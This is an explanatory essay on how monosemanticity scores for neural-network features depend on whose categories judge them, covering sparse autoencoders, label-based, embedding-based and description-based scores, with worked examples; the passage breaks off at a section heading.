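# Whose categories should judge whether a model's internal features are interpretable

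## What a monosemanticity score measures and where human categories enter

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Much of this work looks for parts of the network that stand for something recognisable, such as a dog's snout in a picture or Arabic script in a text. Researchers call a part monosemantic when it seems to stand for one thing, and polysemantic when it stands for several unrelated things. They have also devised scores to measure how monosemantic a part is.

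Any monosemanticity score depends on a decision about which inputs are of the same kind, so disagreements about monosemanticity are partly disagreements about classification. Suppose part of a network responds to photographs of both whales and cod. It will look monosemantic to a scorer who classifies both as sea animals, but polysemantic to one who classifies whales as mammals and cod as fish.

### Neurons, features and superposition

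A neural network processes its input in layers of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. For each input, a layer of 512 neurons produces a list of 512 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space.

Some neurons in image models stand for one thing, such as curves, but many do not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model of their own, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

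The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more things than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each thing rather than a single one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five input variables of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the variables were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each variable was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

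In the pentagon, neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, so when one variable is active, a reading along its neighbour's direction comes out at about 0.31 of the active variable's value instead of zero. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. The network can filter some of it out, and it does little harm when the variables are rarely active together. Larger spaces can also hold far more variables than a plane, because the number of directions almost at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A single neuron contributes to many of these directions, so it responds to many unrelated things.

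Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without it, as Bricken and colleagues illustrate with a small calculation. In their example, a network has one neuron that is either on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, A to D, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron responds to A alone, the network gets A right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower. The mixture is then a fact about the network, whatever words an observer uses to describe it.

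Neurons are often hard to interpret, so researchers turned to features. In most work on scores, a feature is a direction in a layer's activity that researchers treat as one variable, and "unit" means either a neuron or a feature. Authors also use "feature" for the property in the world that the direction tracks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend separating the two senses by calling the direction a vehicle and what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, its content.

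Deciding which directions count as features is harder, and it raises the dispute over human categories before anyone has computed a score. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which lets in arbitrary compounds such as "cat plus car". The second requires a feature to be a property that people understand, which excludes a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover before any chemist does. They provisionally adopted the third, which defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

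### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activity of the first. It rebuilds each list of activations, x, as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here b is a constant offset, each d is a feature's direction, and each f(x) is how strongly that feature is active on the input. The SAE computes these strengths from x and sets negative results to zero. In the basic version, training minimizes both the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of 512 neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096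 features in detail.

Neither quantity refers to a human label. The network under study may have learned from captions or other text that people wrote, but the SAE learns only from that network's activity. Researchers do influence how finely the features divide the subject, because they choose the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072, and a larger dictionary often splits one feature of a smaller dictionary into several. People name a feature afterwards, by looking at the inputs that activate it and describing what those inputs have in common.

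### Precision, recall and F1

Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron as one that is strongly active for two distinct concepts and whose manipulation changes the model's behaviour in connection with both. Experiments can settle most of that definition, but they cannot determine on their own whether two concepts are distinct. Whales and fish, for example, are two concepts or two examples of one, depending on the experimenter's initial list of concepts. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) make this dependence explicit by treating monosemanticity as a relation between units and a set of concepts that someone has fixed at a stated level of detail. Such a set, or taxonomy, may be a list of image labels, a protein database or a manual of diagnoses.

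Once there is a taxonomy, the comparison becomes a matter of counting. Let A be the set of inputs on which a unit is active, and C the set of inputs that belong to some category. With vertical bars for the number of members and ∩ for the overlap,

precision = |A ∩ C| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ C| / |C|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the unit's activations that fall in the category, and recall is the share of the category that activates the unit. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) swaps the two names because it measures how well a label predicts the unit's activity.

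One feature in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. This second percentage, the feature's precision, depends on how strong an activation must be to count as active. It is 25 per cent where the feature is barely active and 98 per cent at activations above 5. The feature also misses some Arabic text, which lowers its recall. In several examples it is inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic feature is active there instead. These counts were possible because a simple program can recognise Arabic characters. No such program exists for "text about fantasy games", and for most features someone or something has to judge which text fits the category.

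An invented example shows how much the taxonomy alone can change the result. Suppose a collection holds 50 pictures of whales, 50 of fish, 25 of octopuses and 150 of land mammals. A feature is active on all the whale and fish pictures and no others.

| Category | Pictures in it | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Mammals | 200 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
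| Sea animals | 125 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Animals | 275 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

A unit's purity is its precision for the category that fits it best. Under a biological taxonomy of mammals, fish and molluscs, this feature has a purity of 0.5. Under a taxonomy that includes "sea animals", its purity is 1.0, though the feature and the pictures have not changed.

The bottom row of the table shows why purity is not enough on its own. A category broad enough to hold the whole collection gives every unit a purity of 1.0, but its poor recall lowers its F1. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether each of 18 measures would drop when they replaced the right category with one that was too narrow or too broad. F1 was among the five that passed, while precision alone failed. But F1 can only rank categories that someone has listed. If "sea animals" is not on the list, the best available F1 is 0.67 and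 the feature looks mediocre.

### Four families of score and their judges

Filus and Pokuciński (2026) observe in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure monosemanticity. The scores in use fall into four families, which differ in who or what decides whether two inputs are of the same kind.

- Labelled categories. The judge is a dataset that people have annotated, and the score records how well the unit's activity matches or separates its labels.
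- An outside embedding model. The judge is another network, which turns each input into a list of numbers. The score is high when the inputs that activate the unit get similar lists.
- A written description. A language model describes what the unit's most activating examples share, and a judge, usually also a language model, uses the description to predict the unit's activity on fresh examples.
- The network's own patterns of activity. The score is high when inputs that activate one feature also activate many of the same other features, so the dictionary of features serves as the judge.

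Human categories enter a monosemanticity score explicitly through labelled data. They also enter through the training of an embedding model. If the model learned to match pictures with captions, the vocabulary of the captions influenced which pictures it places close together.

Descriptions have to be in words, and the judge's instructions can restrict the wording. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reproduces a prompt for a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly a list of concepts points to a single theme, and to name the theme in one to five words. A coherent kind of input that takes a paragraph to explain would score poorly. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) nonetheless measures monosemanticity by how accurately a language model sorts passages. Zhang and Wang are more guarded. They regard success in predicting a feature's activity as evidence of monosemanticity, but say that this evidence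 depends on how specific the concepts are, and on the test data, the model that writes the description and the model that grades it.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score based on the network's own activity, which needs neither labels nor an outside model. They reason that pictures that activate a "bird wings" feature will often also activate features for beaks and feathers. Human categories still enter when the score is checked, since they tested it on photographs from everyday categories and illustrated it with sets of pictures that look coherent or incoherent to a human eye. The score may also fail to separate similar things from things that share a setting. Whales and fish might well share features for water, fins and blue light, and would then score highly together, whether the network represents them as one kind or they only appear in the same surroundings.

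### Five causes of a mismatch

A mismatch occurs when a unit's active inputs do not correspond to any single category in the taxonomy. The whale-and-fish example, with a purity of 0.5, is a mismatch that could have at least five causes.

- A missing label. People have the category, but the taxonomy omits it or the annotators did not apply it. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared features with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts break concepts down into small components of meaning. Some of the patterns they recovered turned out, on checking by hand, to fit a component although HowNet's annotations had not recorded the fact.
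- A difference of grain. The unit and the taxonomy divide the same subject more or less finely. A feature for whales in general would look impure against a list of whale species. Hu and colleagues found the opposite case more often: only a few features matched a whole HowNet component, and it usually took several features, from different layers, to make one up.
- A category people lack. The inputs share a property for which nobody yet has a concept, like the chemical structure in the protein example. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that are coherent and reusable inside a network but have no natural human description, and note that researchers have explored them little.
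- A real mixture. The network uses one unit for things that have nothing in common, as in the calculation with contexts A and B. A richer vocabulary would not turn them into one thing.
- An artefact of the method. The unit, or its score, reflects the SAE more than the network. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which works with numerical summaries of places on Earth, compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs that never learn their directions. Measured above the level of a feature equally active everywhere, the latter still reached between 69 and 87 per cent of the ordinary SAEs' average monosemanticity, depending on the score.

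That last comparison shows that a respectable average score can come largely from sparsity and depend little on any structure the SAE has discovered. This is why researchers want evidence from outside the score.

One source of such evidence is intervention, which means switching a feature off or turning it up to see how the model's output changes. Bricken and colleagues recognised that an SAE could pick up patterns in the training text that the network doesn't use. They therefore removed the Arabic feature's contribution and ran the rest of the model, and its predictions of Arabic text got worse. This is strong evidence that the feature is not an artefact, but weaker evidence about its grain, since removing a feature for just one common class of Arabic tokens would also worsen those predictions.

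### Three answers to whose categories should judge

One answer is that human purposes should decide. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition. They think the most important level of description depends largely on what researchers are trying to do, such as control outputs, understand how a model generalises or detect deception. By this standard, the whale-and-fish feature could represent one category to a user looking for pictures of marine life and two to a user sorting mammals from fish.

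Others would judge features by the model's own computation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features as the units of a network's representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not they align with human concepts. They expect features to diverge further from human concepts as models surpass human abilities. On this account, human concepts can guide the search for features, but a feature can be a single unit even if humans have no name for it.

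A third proposal is that people should learn new concepts from the model. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that humans and machines have different concepts and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between them. They propose creating new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. A useful neologism would be general enough to reuse in many contexts and specific enough to convey something precise. As a demonstration, they created one for response length and used it to control how long a language model's answers were.

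## Image features scored by different judges

For image models, researchers have used labelled datasets, embedding models and an SAE's own features as judges, sometimes on the same units. The scores often differ. Some of the difference comes from the units, but a good deal comes from the judges.

### A fixed list of visual concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) defined a unit's interpretability as how well it aligned with visual concepts that people had already labelled. They merged five collections of annotated pictures into one dataset, Broden, in which every label had to correspond to an English word. The labels covered 468 kinds of scene, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours.

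Their method has three steps:

1. Run all the pictures through the network and record where in each picture the unit is active, and how strongly.
2. Set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of locations, and keep the regions above it.
3. Compare those regions with the regions that people labelled "lamp", "grass" and so on, and find the label with the greatest overlap.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). If A is the set of pixels in the unit's regions and C the set of pixels with a given label,

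IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

IoU ranks labels in the same order as F1, because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). The whale-and-fish feature has an IoU of 0.80 with "sea animals" and 0.50 with "fish". Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best label if the IoU was above 0.04, equivalent to an F1 of only about 0.08. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

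A unit that matched no concept in Broden added nothing to a network's measured interpretability, whatever it responded to. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit could score badly because Broden lacked the understandable concept it matched, and their check with human raters suggests that these missing labels, in the sense used earlier, were common. They took units for which raters had accepted a description written by a person, then asked raters whether the Broden label also fitted. In the first layer of one network, raters accepted 37 per cent of the Broden labels, against 82 per cent of the human descriptions in a second round of rating. In the fifth layer, the figures were 71 and 91 per cent. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor first-layer result to Broden's short list of colours and textures.

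Other disagreements were differences of description. For one unit, the program assigned the label "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit a picture of a crosswalk, so only pictures of other horizontal lines could show which is better.

The list still measured a real property of the network. Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 units and used a rotation to replace each unit with a random mixture of all of them. The next layer can exactly undo this rotation, so the rotated network can make all the same distinctions as the original, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Broden was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the units, which training had aligned with human concepts far better than random mixing would. A match with an incomplete taxonomy can be good evidence that a unit is interpretable, even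 though the lack of a match is poor evidence that it isn't.

### Two newer scores that need labels

Two recent scores also start from labelled categories. They were tested on language models, but calculating them requires only activations and labels, so they would work the same way on labelled pictures.

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, introduced the Feature Monosemanticity Score. It starts with a concept, such as toxicity, and a set of inputs labelled as having it or lacking it. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests on single features, then supplies three measurements:

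- a₀, the accuracy of the best single feature at telling the two groups apart;
- a₁, the accuracy of the best remaining feature once the first is gone;
- b₁ to bₙ, the accuracy of the full tree as it uses more and more features.

From these come a local score, for how much depends on the best feature, and a global score, for how little the other features add to it:

local = 2(a₀ − a₁)

global = 1 − [(b₁ − a₀) + … + (bₙ − a₀)] / n

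FMS = a₀ × (local + global) / 2

The final score for several concepts is the average of their individual scores. In Härle and colleagues' worked example, the best feature is 75 per cent accurate, the local score is 0.10 and the global score is 0.79. The result is the accuracy multiplied by the mean of the other two scores, 0.75 × 0.445, or about 0.33 (they report 0.34), compared with 1 for a perfect feature.

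SAEs trained in the ordinary way on the language model Llama 3 8B scored only 0.26 for toxicity, 0.28 for Shakespearean style and an average of 0.28 for 24 kinds of private information. The local scores were almost zero, which means that when the best feature was removed, another did nearly as well. Härle and colleagues conclude that SAE features are not strictly monosemantic.

The score doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it measures whether a concept has a single feature, while monosemanticity is about whether a feature has a single concept. Suppose two features each identify a concept perfectly. The local score is then 0, the global score is 1 and the FMS is 0.5, although each feature stands for one concept. Something close to this happens in models that place pictures and captions in a shared space. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports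 an average cosine distance of 0.511 between image and text features for 65 everyday categories, where 0 would mean the same direction and 1 a right angle. An SAE trained on both kinds of input tends to give such a concept two features.

How broad a category is also affects the score. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity is hard to isolate because it includes hate speech, profanity and other things. As evidence, they point out that the local score for toxicity nearly doubles, from 0.14 to 0.27, when they remove the best five features instead of one. Those scores come from an SAE that they trained on the labels, a method that also roughly doubled the average FMS. The same SAE might have scored better on a list that included "profanity".

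The other score, from Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compares whole distributions of activation. They argue that a unit active on several concepts may still count as monosemantic if its activations differ clearly from one concept to the next. For each of k concepts, they estimate f, the distribution of the unit's activations on inputs with that label. They then average the k distributions into a mixture, M, and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

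JSD = H(M) − [H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ)] / k

score = √(JSD / log₂ k)

H is entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a distribution is. A unit scores 0 if it behaves identically on every concept and 1 if the concept present can always be identified from its activation. As a special case, a unit whose activations all belong to one concept also scores 1. A layer's score is the average over its units. On a dataset with 14 categories, the average for the language model Gemma 2 2B was 0.41 for its neurons, 0.62 for a smaller SAE and 0.68 for a larger one.

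A unit's ability to separate labels can be very different from its standing for one thing, as an invented example shows. The example uses the earlier collection of pictures, labelled as whales, fish, octopuses or land mammals. Each unit is either on or off unless stated otherwise.

| Unit | Score |
|---|---|
| Active on all whales and nothing else | 1.00 (by the special rule) |
| Active on all whales and one stray fish | 0.63 |
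| Active on all whales and all fish | 0.71 |
| Active on everything, at a different strength for each label | 1.00 |

The unit that responds almost only to whales scores lowest. The unit in the bottom row responds to every picture but gets the maximum score, because the strength of its response identifies the animal. The score measures how much information a unit's activity gives about a given list of categories. This is useful for removing one category from a model's activity without disturbing the rest, and Fereidouni and colleagues later used their estimates for that purpose.

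### An embedding model as judge

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) scores units without labels. Its MonoSemanticity Score is high when the images that activate a unit resemble one another, as measured by an embedding model.

The similarity s of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model produces for them. It is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The unit's activations, a, are rescaled to run from 0 on the picture that activates it least to 1 on the picture that activates it most. The score is an average of s over all pairs of different pictures, i and j, in which each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two activations:

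MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Suppose a unit is fully active on two pictures of whales and half active on a picture of a cod. If the whales have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.3 to the cod, the score is (0.8 + 0.15 + 0.15) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.55.

Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement by asking 71 people 1,000 questions and collecting three answers to each. For each question, people saw the 16 pictures that most activate one unit and the 16 that most activate another, and chose the set that "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority agreed with the score 82.8 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56.6 per cent, little better than chance, when the two units' scores were less than 0.1 apart, and 100 per cent when they were at least 0.8 apart. This is good evidence that the score tracks visual resemblance, but weaker evidence about concepts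 whose members look different, such as things that tell the time.

The judge in that study was DINOv2, a model that learned from pictures without captions. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, agreed with people about as often on the same questions, so the study gives little reason to prefer either. But their scores differ widely. In Pach and colleagues' tables, the original neurons in the last layer of a CLIP model average about 0.01 with DINOv2 as judge and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. The features of one SAE for that layer average 0.12 with DINOv2 and 0.59 with the smaller CLIP model.

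Most of this gap comes from the judges' different starting points. A unit that is equally active on every picture scores the average similarity of the whole collection, because its activations cancel out of the formula. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* calls this score the uniform level. It is close to zero for DINOv2 and close to a half for CLIP, which places even unrelated pictures fairly near each other. The SAE's features improve on the original neurons by about 0.11 under both judges.

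An ordinary neuron's low score may only mean that the neuron is somewhat active on everything. Nearly all of CLIP's neurons score almost exactly the same, and *Decomposing Earth Embeddings* finds that the raw dimensions of the models it studies also score at the uniform level. For example, a neuron might be fully active on 50 pictures of koalas and, after rescaling, sit at 0.4 on 49,950 other pictures. The pairs of koalas would carry less than a hundred-thousandth of the total weight, so the neuron would score at the uniform level even though its strongest activations are all koalas. Some neurons do respond strongly to unrelated things, but a score of 0.01 is not enough to identify them.

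Resemblance also depends on what is being compared. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) used two scores for the features of models that represent places on Earth. One was the visual score just described, and the other replaced visual similarity with geographical closeness, which falls from 1 for the same spot to 0.37 at 500 kilometres and almost to 0 at 3,000. A feature for deserts could do well on the visual score and badly on the geographical one, while a feature for one varied valley could do the reverse. The paper reports a trade-off between the two scores that depends on where the training locations are and which pictures are used for the test. Which score is correct depends on whether the features are supposed to track landscapes or regions.

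A unit's effects may also be coarser or finer than the inputs it responds to. Pach and colleagues describe a feature that responds to golden retrievers. When they turned it up in a model that answers questions about pictures, the model could produce text about dogs of any kind. They suggest that the language part of the model may not draw such fine distinctions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen grain. If so, resemblance among the pictures that activate a unit can be evidence of monosemanticity but cannot settle it, and people still have to choose how fine-grained the explanation should be.

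### Three models as judges of the same pictures

In July 2026, Filus and Pokuciński set out to measure how much the choice of embedding model affects the score, and to offer a replacement for it. They trained SAEs on DINOv3, which, like its predecessor DINOv2, learned from pictures alone, and on CLIP and BLIP2, which combine pictures and text. They used everyday photographs from Mini-ImageNet, a collection with 100 classes. For each model they trained 18 SAEs, varying the dictionary size, the sparsity method and K, the number of features active per picture (10, 32 or 64).

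Their replacement, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, takes its name from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1977 proposed that people judge similarity by weighing the features that two things share against those that only one of them has. Filus and Pokuciński describe each picture by the set of SAE features active on it, counting a feature as active when it exceeds its own average in training. For two pictures with sets A and B,

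similarity = |A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A only| + β|B only|)

They set α and β to 1, which makes this the same ratio as Bau and colleagues' IoU, with features in place of pixels. If one bird picture activates "wings", "beak", "feathers" and "sky", and another activates "wings", "beak", "feathers" and "branch", the two pictures share three features out of five, so their similarity is 0.6. A feature's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of the pictures that activate it.

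To test the embedding-based score, they used each of the three models as the judge. CLIP gave the highest scores, BLIP2 came next and DINOv3 gave the lowest. The models rank in the same order by how tightly they bunch their embeddings, measured by the average cosine similarity between pictures.

| Model | Average cosine similarity | Correlation between embedding-based and Tversky scores, across 18 SAEs |
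|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.22 to 0.90 |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.93 |

The first column is effectively each judge's uniform level, so its order matches the formula's prediction. A CLIP score of 0.6 and a DINOv3 score of 0.2 could describe equally coherent features. When each model judged its own SAEs, CLIP came first in all 18 configurations. On the Tversky score, CLIP led in 13 and BLIP2 in 5, and the gaps were smaller.

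The correlations in the last column compare how the two scores rank the features within one SAE, with each model acting as its own judge. For DINOv3, 16 of the 18 are above 0.75. Filus and Pokuciński attribute the wider spread for CLIP to its bunched embeddings. That can only be part of the explanation, because raising every feature's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, and the judge is the same CLIP model whether the correlation is 0.22 or 0.90. Poorly performing SAEs probably account for much of the disagreement. The three lowest values, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.35, all come from SAEs that use one of the two sparsity methods with K set to 10. These SAEs had lost much of what CLIP represents. A simple classifier could identify the class of a picture from their features only 56 to 71 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent from CLIP's original activity. With the same sparsity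 method and K set to 64, the correlations are between 0.87 and 0.90.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared several standard measures for image SAEs, including the MonoSemanticity Score, on photographs of birds and everyday objects. They found that the measures did not correlate with one another or with a score based on written descriptions, which they had checked against human judgement.

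Filus and Pokuciński also show two DINOv3 features that the two scores rank in opposite order. The first responds to islands and musical instruments, and the second to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The Tversky score is higher for the first, at 0.12 against 0.05. The embedding-based score is about 0.3 for both, but slightly higher for the second. Filus and Pokuciński count this in favour of the Tversky score, because the second feature looks plainly polysemantic. But islands and musical instruments are also different things, and the judgment that two kinds of picture are better than four comes from a person looking at them.

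### Whether the Tversky score escapes human categories

The calculation uses no labels and no outside model. If the SAE was trained on DINOv3, the underlying network also learned without captions. In that sense, this score comes closer than the others to evaluating features by the model's own computation.

The score still reflects the SAE's own biases. Pictures can share many features because they share a setting, as in the example of whales and fish in water. The reverse error is also possible. A feature for stripes might respond to zebras, deckchairs and flags, which have little else in common, and would get a low score although "stripes" is a single concept. Filus and Pokuciński accept that the score suits natural photographs, where things that belong together tend to appear together. To guard against accidental overlaps, they suggest also checking how much the embeddings of a feature's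 active pictures vary, which again requires an embedding model.

The score is always above zero because any two pictures in a feature's active set share at least that feature. If ten features are active on each picture and the pair share no others, the similarity is 1/19, or 0.05. With 64 active features, it is 1/127, or 0.008. Scores near the minimum therefore rise when K falls, even if the features become no more coherent. Filus and Pokuciński found clearly higher scores at K = 10 with one of the two sparsity methods, and the higher minimum may explain some of that increase.

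Human categories are most visible in the validation. Filus and Pokuciński trained a simple classifier to recognise the 100 Mini-ImageNet classes from an SAE's features. For each class, they switched off between 1 and 32 of the features the classifier relied on most and measured how far its accuracy on that class fell. They then tested whether SAEs with higher average scores showed larger falls. For CLIP, the Tversky score was the better predictor. With four features off, its correlation with the fall was 0.86, compared with 0.65 for the embedding-based score. With 16 or more off, neither correlation was statistically significant. For DINOv3, the embedding-based score was slightly better throughout, and for BLIP2, the better predictor changed as the number of features grew.

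These results support the Tversky score as a measure of how well an SAE concentrates each Mini-ImageNet class in a few features. People chose those classes, so the main evidence that the score measures anything useful depends on human categories, even though its formula doesn't use them. A feature for stripes, or for some regularity that nobody has named, would contribute little to any single class, and switching it off would have little measurable effect. The 18 SAEs behind each correlation also differ in K, and a small K tends both to raise the score and to concentrate a class in fewer features, so part of the correlation may come from K alone.

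### Features and the species taxonomy

Everyday categories like "boat" and "food" are easy to criticize because nobody claims they are precise. Biological classification has a better claim to precision. Pach and colleagues compared it with the features of an SAE, using iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of living things arranged in a tree of species.

They used a Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls because its features come in nested groups. The smallest group has to rebuild the network's activity as well as it can alone, the next adds more features to it, and so on. Early features therefore tend to be broad and later ones specific. Pach and colleagues set the group sizes at 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536, to correspond to the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families in the tree.

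To place a feature in the tree, they took the 16 pictures that activated it most. For every pair, they found the lowest branch of the tree containing both species, and they averaged the depths of those branches. Depth 1 is a kingdom, 2 a phylum, 3 a class, 4 an order and 5 a family. If the features had matched the taxonomy level by level, the averages would have risen from 1 to 5. The actual figures were:

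| Group of features | Matching level | Average depth | Average MonoSemanticity Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Kingdom | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| Second | Phylum | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| Third | Class | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | Order | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| Fifth | Family | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy of features can align with the human one. The table supports only the weaker claim that later features tend to be more specific. Depth decreases from the first group to the second, barely changes from the third to the fourth, and varies overall by little more than one level of the tree. The three features in the position of kingdoms respond to sets of species that are, on average, more closely related than members of the same class. Pach and colleagues chose the numbers of features to match the numbers of branches, so that match is not evidence that the two hierarchies agree.

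An average depth can also hide a mixture. Suppose a feature's top 16 pictures show eight species from one family of whales and eight from one family of fish. Of the 120 pairs, 56 lie within a family, at depth 5, and 64 pair a whale with a fish, at depth 2, because both belong to the phylum of chordates. The average is 3.4, which would suggest that the feature responds to a group between a class and an order. But biologists recognise no group at that level containing only these whales and fish.

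Closer agreement would have been informative, because biologists built the taxonomy on evidence that was not in the network's training data, such as anatomy and DNA. But appearance or captions could also have explained it. Related species usually look alike, so a network that sorted pictures purely by appearance would reproduce much of the taxonomy. CLIP also learned from captions, and many captions of wildlife photographs name the animal. Disagreement would not show that the features were defective either, since CLIP's training did not require it to track ancestry. Animals that look more like distant relatives than close ones would make a better test. If a feature grouped dolphins with cows and left out sharks, appearance alone would be unlikely to explain it, though captions still might.

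## Feature descriptions written and graded by language models

Text has no single classification, like the tree of species for organisms, that covers everything a feature might respond to. Researchers who study language models therefore often have another language model write a short description of each feature to serve as its category.

### How the pipeline works

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 and used it to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, one of the company's older models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, outline the original procedure and its successors, which share four steps:

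1. Run a large collection of text through the model and pick out passages that strongly activate the feature.
2. Show these passages to a language model, the describer, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a language model, the grader, and ask it to predict the feature's activity on new passages.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activity.

In the original version, the grader estimated how active the feature was on every token, and the score was the correlation between the estimates and the real activations. Researchers now often use two tests that need less computation. In detection, the grader decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the grader sees passages with some words marked and decides whether those words activate the feature.

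*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a current version of detection. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini described the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. It then used only that description to judge which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Average accuracy was 0.866 in a network that allows only a few neurons to be active at once, and 0.667 in an ordinary network of the same width. The paper presents these results as a test of monosemanticity.

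A high score doesn't show that a description has the right breadth. Suppose a feature responds only to text about whales, which makes up one passage in 1,000, and the describer writes "animals". If 5 per cent of other passages mention animals, the grader will be right about all the passages that activate the feature and 95 per cent of those that don't, for a score of 0.975. But in ordinary text, only about one in 51 of the passages that fit the description would activate the feature, a precision of 2 per cent. The score is still high because half of the test passages activate the feature and most of the others don't mention animals.

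A high score also doesn't show that a feature stands for one thing, because a description can join unrelated things with "and". One of Heap and colleagues' features has a description that covers both the word fragments "inst", as in "install", and "intim", as in "intimidate". A fuzzing score is the chance that the grader rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This description scored 0.970. Even a wrong description can score well. Another feature's description mentions words starting with "Re", but the examples printed beside it are names such as Kreep, Kreikas and Kreber. It scored 0.961, perhaps because marks on a fragment of a name look different from marks on random words.

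Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues acknowledge in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) that descriptions in words may leave out complex syntactic structures and some algorithmic concepts. The grader also has to decide what fits the description. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an expert checked a feature that several language models had associated with the word "missing". The expert found few matches and rejected the descriptions, but accepted them after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". Only the expert's reading of "missing" had broadened, since the feature and the passages were the same both times.

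### One neuron with several apparent meanings

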